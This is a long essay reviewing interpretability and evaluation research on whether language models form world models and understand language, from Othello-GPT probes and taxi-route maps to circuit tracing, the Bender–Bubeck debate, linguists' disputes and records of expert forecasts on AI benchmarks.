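In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Finding the legal moves therefore requires knowing the discs' current colours, which a list of past moves does not include.

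In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small model with GPT's design, on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. The model was not given the rules or shown a board. Its vocabulary was 60 arbitrary tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and nothing indicated which squares were neighbours. In games it had not seen, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

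A nonlinear probe could then read the board from the trained model's internal state, getting as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training. Linear probes on the trained model got at least 20% wrong.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas the linear probes had been trained to detect black and white. Suppose the model stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". On black's turns +1 means black, and on white's turns it means white, so no fixed weight can convert the number into a colour. Linear probes worked well once they were trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead.

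Li and colleagues also changed the represented board. They adjusted the internal state *x* in small steps,

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *L* is the probe's penalty for reading anything other than the desired board and *α* sets the size of the step. In each of 2,000 test cases they changed one square, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Half of the cases used positions that no legal game can reach. In those, the model made an average of 0.06 errors per position, whereas its predictions from before the edit would have produced 2.59. The training games cannot have contained these positions, so a memorised list of situations and replies does not explain the result.

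This is strong evidence that predicting sequences can lead a network to build and use a model of what produced them. The 2021 claim was wrong as a general statement about systems trained on form. But Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the world it describes.

### Colour words and robot programs

A 2021 study of colour words by Mostafa Abdou, Ellie Pavlick and colleagues came closer to ordinary language. They compared how BERT and similar models represent these words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements matched significantly better than chance, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. This supports the premise of the argument from similar structure, that text carries information about how colours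 relate to one another. But the researchers did not edit the representations, so the study doesn't show that the models use this information when they write about colour.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a question close to Bender and Koller's Java thought experiment. They used a simple language in which five commands move a robot around a grid and make it pick up or put down markers. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and then a program that turned each starting grid into its result. They trained the model only to predict the next token, and by the end of training it could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

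The training text never showed what happened between the start and the finish, so Jin and Rinard tested whether, after each command, probes could read the robot's position and direction, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Averaged over these features, a linear probe was 63% accurate and the most powerful probe was 82% accurate. The probes' accuracy rose closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

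The probes might have been working out the positions themselves from a record of the commands. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands meant, for example by swapping left and right turns, and training new probes to read the resulting positions from the same internal states. If the model stored only the commands, the new positions should have been as easy to read as the old ones. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points for the linear probe, but by only 1.7 for the most powerful one. A more drastic change of meanings produced drops of 10.1 and 6.2 points. So positions were easier to read under the original meanings, but a powerful probe could work out much of the answer itself. Jin and Rinard call this an intervention, but they changed the meanings of the commands, not the model's states, so they did not show that the model uses what the probes read.

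Jin and Rinard's model learned part of the meaning of its programs without being specially equipped to interpret unit tests, which Bender and Koller thought a learner would need. The result doesn't answer their other argument, that input-output examples like those in unit tests already provide partial grounding. Such examples were also far more common in the model's training data than on GitHub, where most code has none.

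### Good predictions from a poor map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that choosing legal moves is weak evidence of an internal model. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

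Vafa and colleagues trained models on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NW E". Some models learned from the shortest routes and others from random wandering. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of places 97% of the time. But when the researchers forced it to take a detour at 1% of turns, it completed only about two-thirds of its routes without making an impossible turn.

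They also tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead, as it should if it tracks its location. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness on puzzles about seating three people. It solved every fully specified puzzle, but scored 0.21 on treating two sets of clues as equivalent when they left the same arrangements open.

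When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the same models' internal states and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model.

| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
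|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns (Vafa and colleagues) | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Treating equivalent routes alike (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes with hostile detours at 75% of turns (Vafa and colleagues) | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections a probe identifies at least 90% of the time (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Street connections a probe recovers (Beckmann and colleagues) | 23.5% | 89.2% |

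The random-walk model holds an accurate map and uses it. When Beckmann and colleagues edited its internal state to place the taxi at a different intersection, it usually chose the correct turn from there. Most of its errors came from losing track of the current intersection. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal state, so the representations overlap, and the signal for the current one can become too weak on long trips unlike those in training. Strengthening that signal after every move raised the score for equivalent routes from 0.52 to 0.69, which supports this explanation, though many errors remained.

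Vafa and colleagues were therefore probably wrong about what the random-walk model had learned, but right that it was unreliable. The models trained on shortest routes did lack a good map, even though they gave excellent directions. It matters that purposeful data produced the worse map, because people mostly write with a purpose, as drivers take sensible routes. The results for Othello were similar. Li and colleagues' model trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' tests, while one trained on championship games failed them, although it also had far fewer games to learn from.

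### Orbits without gravity

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

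They ran a related test on Othello by giving each board position a random label and training models on a few examples. A model that organises games by board position should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70, no better than an untrained copy (0.71). This doesn't contradict the editing experiment, because a model can use a board to predict moves without using it when it learns a new task.

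Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the model's failure with orbits to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their model learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had.

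To get forces, they also had to shorten its memory. For a small time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is roughly

*r*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ(Δ*t*)²,

where *a*ₜ is the acceleration that gravity causes. A model with a long record of positions can simply continue the ellipse. One that sees only the last few has to work out something equivalent to *a*ₜ, and the model with a short memory did develop representations of force. Liu and colleagues' problem was easier, since their sun never changed mass. Their result still shows that the earlier failure was not a general limit on learning by prediction. But it took researchers who knew what they were looking for to choose the right memory length, and accurate predictions alone would not have told them whether the model had found forces or ellipses.

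### Tracing steps in commercial models

These networks were all small, and each learned a single task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the network with an approximation made of "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Researchers can then trace which features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

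When Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer, Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. So the model identified the state as a step towards the answer, although a direct association of "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin" also contributed. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. Suppressing them made it end the line with a different rhyming word.

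The method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the approximation may differ from the real network. Earlier studies of this kind also relied on people's ad hoc judgments of what each feature does, a weakness Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG*. They automated the descriptions and found groups of features in one of Meta's Llama models that caused it to give harmful advice. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group features and found the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues are therefore unlikely to have just picked a lucky example.

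These findings are good evidence that large models sometimes reason through intermediate steps. They are less direct evidence about Bender and Koller's principle, because the companies had also trained these models with human feedback.

### Andrew Ng and the step from Othello to language

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, is the clearest example of an expert citing this research as a reason for his view. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, he called Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration" that language models build world models. He concluded that language models understand the world "to some extent", but noted that there is no agreed scientific test of understanding.

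Ng wrote that he had "little doubt" that models trained on human text build world models too. One reason he gave was that large models trained to follow instructions in English can often follow them in other languages. His claim was a guess in 2023, because Othello-GPT had learned from random games, and its data fully determined the world it learned about. The later work on Claude supports him for some facts, but the taxi and orbit studies show that good predictions don't guarantee a good world model.

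### A theory of combined skills

Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* reported in January 2024 that a mathematical argument had "convinced experts like Hinton". Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Anirudh Goyal, who worked at Google DeepMind, made the argument in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023).

Their theory treats each piece of text as requiring several skills, such as understanding irony or the word "because", drawn at random from a very long list. A model counts as understanding a text if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it. The theory assumes that errors on these questions closely follow the model's excess loss, the part of its prediction error that a perfect model would avoid. It also relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that making a model and its training data ten times larger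 roughly halves the excess loss.

Suppose each text needs eight skills, mixed at random, and a model fails on 10% of texts. The random mixing limits how many skills can have a high failure rate. Arora and Goyal's formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of no more than about 31%.

The main step extends this guarantee to combinations of skills. After a tenfold increase in scale, the model fails on about 5% of texts. If we join the texts in pairs and count a pair as a failure when the model fails on either text, at most 10% of pairs fail. Each pair of texts involves 16 random skills, or eight random pairs of skills. These are the same numbers as before, with pairs of skills in place of single skills, so the guarantee holds for pairs too. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four.

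With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ordered groups of eight, while a large training set of the time had about 10¹³ tokens. A model that can handle most of those groups must therefore be handling combinations it never saw. This follows from the theory's assumptions, but much of the conclusion is already contained in them, because if new text consists of new combinations, a model that keeps improving on new text must be coping with them. Real writing also doesn't mix skills at random. Long division and irony, for example, rarely appear together. The theory doesn't explain how a model combines skills, and its guarantee covers only text like the training data.

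Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested the idea by asking models to write a few sentences on an unusual topic, such as duelling, that combined randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor and everyday physics. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of its correct answers used a combination of skills and topic that was not in its training data. They treated this as evidence that GPT-4 had gone beyond a stochastic parrot, which they took to mean a system limited to combinations in its training data. Bender and colleagues had meant a system that joins pieces of language without reference to meaning. Such a system could also produce new combinations, so the test refutes the narrower claim but does not settle theirs.

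### Whether the studies or the products changed minds

Hinton told Quanta Magazine that Arora and Goyal's theory was "the most rigorous method I have seen" for showing that GPT-4 was much more than a stochastic parrot. But he had long believed that networks can capture meaning, and his alarm in May 2023 had come partly from what GPT-4 could do. Ng recalls that he and Hinton agreed, in a conversation published that June, that models understand the world. The theory came out in July, so it probably gave Hinton a better argument for something he already believed.

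Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft, also praised the theory in the article. In March 2023 he and his colleagues had published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on their experiments with GPT-4, so he too had been impressed by the model before he saw the mathematics. Even Arora said that many people found GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 "a little bit eerie".

The personal accounts from Potts, Callison-Burch and Hofstadter fit this pattern. All three described what the models could do, and none gave a probe or a theorem as the reason he changed his mind. Li and colleagues released the Othello work in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, but most of the well-known statements came after people had used ChatGPT or GPT-4. This timing is only suggestive, since research takes time to spread and few researchers have explained in detail what persuaded them.

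If experts were persuaded mainly by using the products, many of them changed their minds on the kind of evidence that the taxi and orbit studies show to be unreliable. They saw good answers and inferred how the models had produced them. This mattered less for a forecaster who only wanted to know what the next model could do, because that forecaster only had to predict the answers.

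## Researchers who kept their position, and their reasons

Many experts who have used chatbots still deny that language models understand, mainly for three kinds of reason. Some define meaning or understanding in a way that no performance could satisfy. Some argue that people supply the meaning they find in a chatbot's output. Others think the models' competence is brittle and will keep failing on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers often combine these reasons, which makes it easy to miss that a test result can be strong evidence against one and irrelevant to another.

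### Meaning supplied by the reader

On 25 March 2025 Emily Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck, who had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, on whether chatbots understand. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), an account of the event by its hosts, she argued that a chatbot makes sense only because the people talking to it make sense of it.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that readers combine the words with their beliefs about what the writer knows and wants, then ask what the writer must have been trying to convey. Most people suppose instead that a writer packs meaning into words and a reader unpacks it. On her account, readers have to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do so automatically, so when a machine produces fluent text they imagine a mind "that isn't there".

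Bender's February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), gives an example of how much a listener adds to a speaker's words. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks a friend if it is raining. The friend says yes. The first person concludes that the friend recommends the umbrella, and the friend objects, "I didn't say that." The friend had only confirmed the rain, and the first person inferred the advice by guessing the friend's purpose.

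Her best evidence that people make such guesses about machines is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot. It could turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping the pronouns and adding a stock phrase. Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

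This is a strong reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot has understood, even when experts report it, but it is not evidence that the chatbot hasn't understood. People also imagine a mind behind a human writer's words, and there they are correct. If people were equally likely to feel understood by a system that understands and by one that doesn't, the feeling would be no evidence either way.

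One way to test the claim that readers supply the meaning is to remove the reader. ELIZA's replies are worth something only to a person who reads them charitably. The proof-checking language Lean cannot interpret charitably, but it accepted every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in November 2026. Bubeck had said in the debate that mathematicians would not accept a breakthrough by a language model until humans fully grasped it, but the two communities certified this one even though Alpöge had published no readable version. So readers do not supply everything of value in a model's output. Bender could answer that Lean also only manipulates form, and that a correct proof means nothing until a person interprets it. That may be so, but the argument would then rest on her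 definition of meaning rather than on the psychology of readers.

She also asks for evidence that researchers could provide. In the debate she called the claim that language models understand extraordinary, and said the data needed to check it must not be hidden. In "Artificial Intelligence" she writes that claims about a model's abilities extrapolate from a limited set of test questions, and remain unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its answers. Researchers can now provide some of this. Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models from non-profit organisations, have public training data, and the work that traced how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin is a small piece of such a theory. Bubeck agreed with her that benchmarks do not show understanding. He thought people could judge it only by interacting with the system and probing how deep its understanding goes, but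 this is risky because ELIZA easily fooled people who talked to it.

### A definition that performance cannot satisfy

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that performing a task people associate with intelligence, even flawlessly, does not make a system intelligent. They list "understand" among the words that mislead people about these systems. In support, they quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling the part G0034 instead, then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding. His advice allows that the researcher might succeed, but Bender and Inie do not say what success would look like.

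Bender's earlier position was more open to evidence. In *Linguistics and Language Models*, Rogers, Schneider and colleagues report on a seminar in Germany in July 2025, where ten researchers met under the name "Post-cephalopod" to decide whether the octopus argument still applied. They noted that Bender and Koller, unlike Searle, had not believed that symbols alone were enough for perfect behaviour, and had allowed that manipulating symbols could amount to understanding under the right conditions. The group thought that Bender and Koller would accept quite thin grounding, such as images alongside the text.

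Today's leading chatbots learn from images and from human ratings, so the 2020 argument does not cover them. Yet Bender writes in 2026 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are "at a fundamental level" still only manipulating linguistic form. The group at the seminar noted that these models convert images into abstract symbols too, and that if symbols from text are not meaning, it is unclear why symbols from pictures should be. This point could support Bender's claim, but if correct, it also means the concession about images was a mistake.

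Bender's conclusion has stayed the same, but her reasons for it have shifted. In her February lecture she emphasised that communication is a joint activity, in which people work out together what they mean, and said that machines are not designed to be in relationships. If meaning is something people make with one another, a chatbot lacks it because of what it is, however well it performs, and more data cannot supply it. Such a definition is legitimate, just as a forged banknote is not genuine money even if no bank can detect it, because of where it came from. But a perfect forgery can still be spent, and by the same reasoning Bender's definition gives no grounds for expecting a model to fail at anything.

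Much of what Bender cares about does not depend on the definition of understanding. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, she and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on Google's ethical AI team, mainly want to help people resist exaggerated claims about AI. Their first chapter describes Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in January 2020 after a program wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a frame from a video of a theft. The program was not a language model, and the arrest would have been just as wrong if the program had understood English. A reader can accept the book's warnings about such harms and still think that chatbots understand.

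### Brittle competence and the limits of text

Yann LeCun is less skeptical than Bender. In a 2022 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning accepted that language models have a "shallow understanding", but argued that it would never approach human thinking because most of what people know is not in language. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that builds models of the physical world, so he now has a commercial interest in this view.

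One of his arguments compares quantities of data. In lectures in 2025 he estimated that a large language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

By LeCun's estimate, a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes as the model has from a large part of the web. A year earlier he had estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the models of the time. The comparison therefore depends on a figure that he has revised by a factor of ten. The number of bytes is also a poor measure of what a learner can use, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while people write down what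 they think is worth recording. And children blind from birth learn to speak and to reason about objects without any of this visual data, though they can still touch things and move around.

In her lecture, Bender criticised Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, and a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, for likening language models to deafblind people. She called the comparison dehumanizing because nobody can show that a model has an inner life. The point about blind children doesn't depend on that comparison. It shows only that a person can do without one source of data, and doesn't settle whether a program can manage with text alone.

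LeCun has also argued that writing one token after another is bound to go wrong. He applies the arithmetic of accumulating errors, which Dziri and Choi's team used for multiplication, to everything a model writes. If one token in 1,000 is a mistake, a text of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none. This argument has failed as a general limit on what reasoning models can do, because it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens, correct an error along the way and reach the right answer.

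His wider claim is still open, and evidence could settle it. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without training for the task. If a system built mainly on a language model learned new physical tasks this quickly, he would have to give up his view. In January 2025 he said that the current approach would probably last another three to five years, a forecast that can be checked from 2028. His example of an object on a moving table failed much sooner because it tested answering a question in words, which is what text-trained models do best.

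### The dispute among linguists

Some linguists care less about whether the models understand than about whether studying them can reveal anything about human language. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that it can. They reject both the view that the models are irrelevant and the view that they have made linguistic theory obsolete. They treat a language model roughly as biologists treat a fruit fly, as a model system that differs greatly from a person but is much easier to experiment on.

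Such experiments have to account for how common the words are. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the first about 64 times more likely, because its words are more common. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in only one respect. After "The keys to the cabinet", a program that used only the nearest noun would continue with "is". In tests of this kind GPT-2 nearly always gives the correct verb, here "are", a higher probability, so it must be keeping track of the subject.

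*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article together with critical commentaries. In one of the harshest, *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that human language rests on a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, with phrases inside phrases, and that these structures determine meaning, while language models only analyse flat strings of words. They compare this to the mathematician Andrey Markov's 1913 study of how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They conclude that a model may quack like a duck but in its current form "can never be one".

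In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald call this reasoning the "String Statistics Strawman". Children learn from a stream of sound, but nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A system can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Some grammars, for example, build a tree for each sentence and give every branching a probability. This is a good answer to the claim that no such model could have the right structures. Experiments are still needed to show whether a particular model has them. Futrell and Mahowald cite studies that found such structures by altering models' internal states.

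Bolhuis had also made an earlier prediction that turned out wrong. In 2015 he, Noam Chomsky and three others argued that statistical methods would be unable to tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?", unless someone built formal structures into them. Neural networks without such structures have since done well on many controlled tests of how question words connect to later gaps in a sentence, though researchers still disagree about how complete this ability is.

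Bolhuis and colleagues now rely more on impossible languages, such as those with rules that count words. They cite brain scans in which a network involving Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently when people learned such rules. They argue that models learn impossible languages as well as real ones, which two studies found for English text written backwards. They object that the hardest language for models in Kallini and Potts's experiments was just randomly shuffled words, which is not a language at all. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered language in those experiments was harder than English. They add that in one of the brain studies, people learned the impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. If learning both disqualifies a model, it would disqualify those people too, unless the difference in brain response is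 what matters.

A working group at the German seminar imagined twins separated at birth, one of whom grows up in a community whose language has a counting rule. In their scenario, scans show that this twin uses unusual parts of the brain for it. The researchers disagreed about whether this would mean that the language isn't a natural language or that the neuroscience was wrong.

Rogers and colleagues also report the group's idea for a fairer experiment. In "Pick the book on the table up", "up" comes after the whole phrase "the book on the table". Researchers could compare this pattern with an artificial one in which "up" always comes a fixed number of words after the verb. If models learned both equally well, that would support Bolhuis and colleagues' view of how models differ from children. But it would be little evidence of whether models understand language, since a person with an unusual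 talent for learning counting patterns would not understand English any less.

The same is true of their argument about energy. They point out that xAI reportedly needs 70 megawatts to run 100,000 chips in Memphis, 3.5 million times the 20 watts a human brain uses. Futrell and Mahowald answer that linguists often train their own small models with about 36 cents' worth of electricity. An inefficient learner can still learn, so the comparison with the brain is only a reason to doubt that models learn as children do.

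Other critics raised doubts that are harder to answer. Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland imagines aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. He has called the inference that such good performance must come from humanlike processing the "argument from amazingness". Futrell and Mahowald think scientists should study the aliens anyway, much as dolphins researching how to catch prey would learn something from sharks. That is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't answer Resnik's question. The aliens might also understand English even if their brains work differently from ours, so Resnik need not disagree with Futrell and Mahowald about understanding.

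Bunzeck and colleagues object that the models learn patterns without using language to interact with anyone, which is close to Bender's concern. Futrell and Mahowald concede that models trained only to predict text fall short here, and expect agents that pursue goals with users to do better. Goodale and Mascarenhas defend formal semantics, the mathematical study of how meanings combine. They say it deliberately leaves aside what a word like "lion" means, so a model's grasp of such words doesn't threaten it. Rawski and Heinz call the article's centrist position "an illusion" and think it would end up absorbing linguistic theory.

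Futrell and Mahowald also accuse some critics of treating the limitations of current models as permanent. Their example is Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 critique of an early neural network that learned the English past tense. Much of it attacked the "Wickelphones" that the network used to represent sounds. The criticism was correct, but researchers soon abandoned Wickelphones, so it revealed little about later networks. A test by Elliot Murphy and colleagues may also be growing outdated. They asked models whether a sentence made entirely from an invented word, "glart", was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer, with a sensible caveat about how the verb might work. This was a single prompt, as they acknowledge, and it does not show that Murphy's other examples are outdated.

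### When an unchanged view is consistent

Someone who has not changed their mind since 2020 may have seen no evidence that bears on their claim. This is true of Searle's followers and of anyone who defines meaning as something people make together. A view becomes insulated from evidence when its holder counts language models' failures in its favour but refuses to count their successes against it.

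A rule of probability shows why this is a mistake. If *H* is the claim that a model understands and *E* is the event that it passes a test, then

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* | *E*) *P*(*E*) + *P*(*H* | not *E*) *P*(not *E*).

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a model understands and a 50% chance that it will pass a test. If a failure would lower her estimate that it understands to 5%, a pass has to raise it to 15%. If a pass would leave her estimate at 10%, a failure has to leave it there too.

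Bender comes close to breaking this rule in a note on translation. In "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", "they" most likely refers to the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the protestors, and a French translator needs a different pronoun. Bender writes that choosing correctly in general requires understanding the text and knowing about society, although patterns in the words can approximate it. Errors would then suggest a lack of understanding, but correct choices could always be explained as approximation. To make this a test, she would have to say how accurate the translations must be, and on what kinds of new sentences, before approximation stops being the better explanation. She could also treat the errors only as evidence that the systems are unreliable, which would be consistent with her definition. Bender and Inie do predict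 that such systems are likely to "under-deliver", which the systems' performance could refute.

"Post-cephalopod" raises a related problem. Each time a model satisfies one objection, a critic can add another, such as how many aspects of human experience the model must represent or whether it must simulate biology. Adding a requirement is reasonable if a new result exposes a gap in the old test, as happened when researchers found the cues that had helped BERT, but less reasonable if the only reason for adding it is that a model passed the old test.

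People who were convinced early that models understand can protect their view from contrary evidence just as easily. In the debate, Bubeck said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and lies on a continuum. The seminar group considered a similar view, on which even a household cleaning robot understands a little. If every success shows some understanding and every failure shows only less of it, no result could show that a model has none. Geoffrey Hinton's theory of meaning already applied to his tiny family-tree network in 1986, so he has never needed a better model to confirm it, and a worse one would not have refuted it.

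Believers also have ready explanations for failures, such as a badly worded prompt or a model that is too small. These explanations have often been right, as the later history of GPT-3's mistakes shows, but they have to meet the same standard as the sceptics' talk of approximation. Someone who blames the prompt should be able to find a better one that works on new questions. If they blame size, they should say how large a model would have to be for its failure to change their mind. Ilya Sutskever lowered his expectations of scaling when models kept reintroducing bugs they had just fixed, but he did not say whether those bugs also counted against his earlier claim about prediction and understanding.

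## How experts' dated predictions about AI turned out

People on both sides of the argument about whether language models understand can explain away an awkward result. This is much harder to do when a forecast includes a number and a date. Good forecasters also state how sure they are. A forecaster is calibrated if their 10% predictions come true about 10% of the time, their 50% predictions about half the time, and so on. Even a calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised, so a single miss proves little unless the forecaster had given the outcome almost no chance.

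### A contest on two benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. His group had helped create two of them: MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per question by predicting the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

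The record on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that date was early.

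Timing only partly excuses the forecasters' error on MATH. Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the forecasts had come due a day earlier, they would have been slightly too optimistic. But the forecasters had given almost no probability to a jump this large at any point in the year.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. To check whether this was the problem, Steinhardt looked at a forecast without that limit, which he had commissioned separately from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety had given only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would exceed Minerva's 2022 score.

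A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested, admitting the benefit of hindsight, that forecasters could have done better by looking at LAMBADA, an older language benchmark. The best score on it had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. The commenter reasoned that when few people have tried a test, a low score may mostly reflect lack of effort, so forecasters should allow for a big jump.

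Progress on recognising images altered to fool the software was slower than the contest's forecasters predicted, so the contest did not show that forecasters always underestimate progress in AI.

Steinhardt believed that most machine learning researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He had little evidence for this and no recorded forecasts from the researchers, but he had expected slower progress himself, and one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

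In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. This time the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he attributed the improvement partly to writing down numbers that someone would check, rather than making casual remarks in a hallway. That is plausible, but he was scoring only two questions, and Minerva's result had already removed much of the uncertainty by showing that the usual methods worked on MATH.

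### Experts against generalists in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Three years later, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the questions that had been settled. Four of these were about AI benchmarks and competitions, and the table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

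| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The penalty used to train language models, −log *p*, is also a standard way to score forecasters. For these averages, the experts' mean penalty is about 1.6 and the superforecasters' is about 2.6. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

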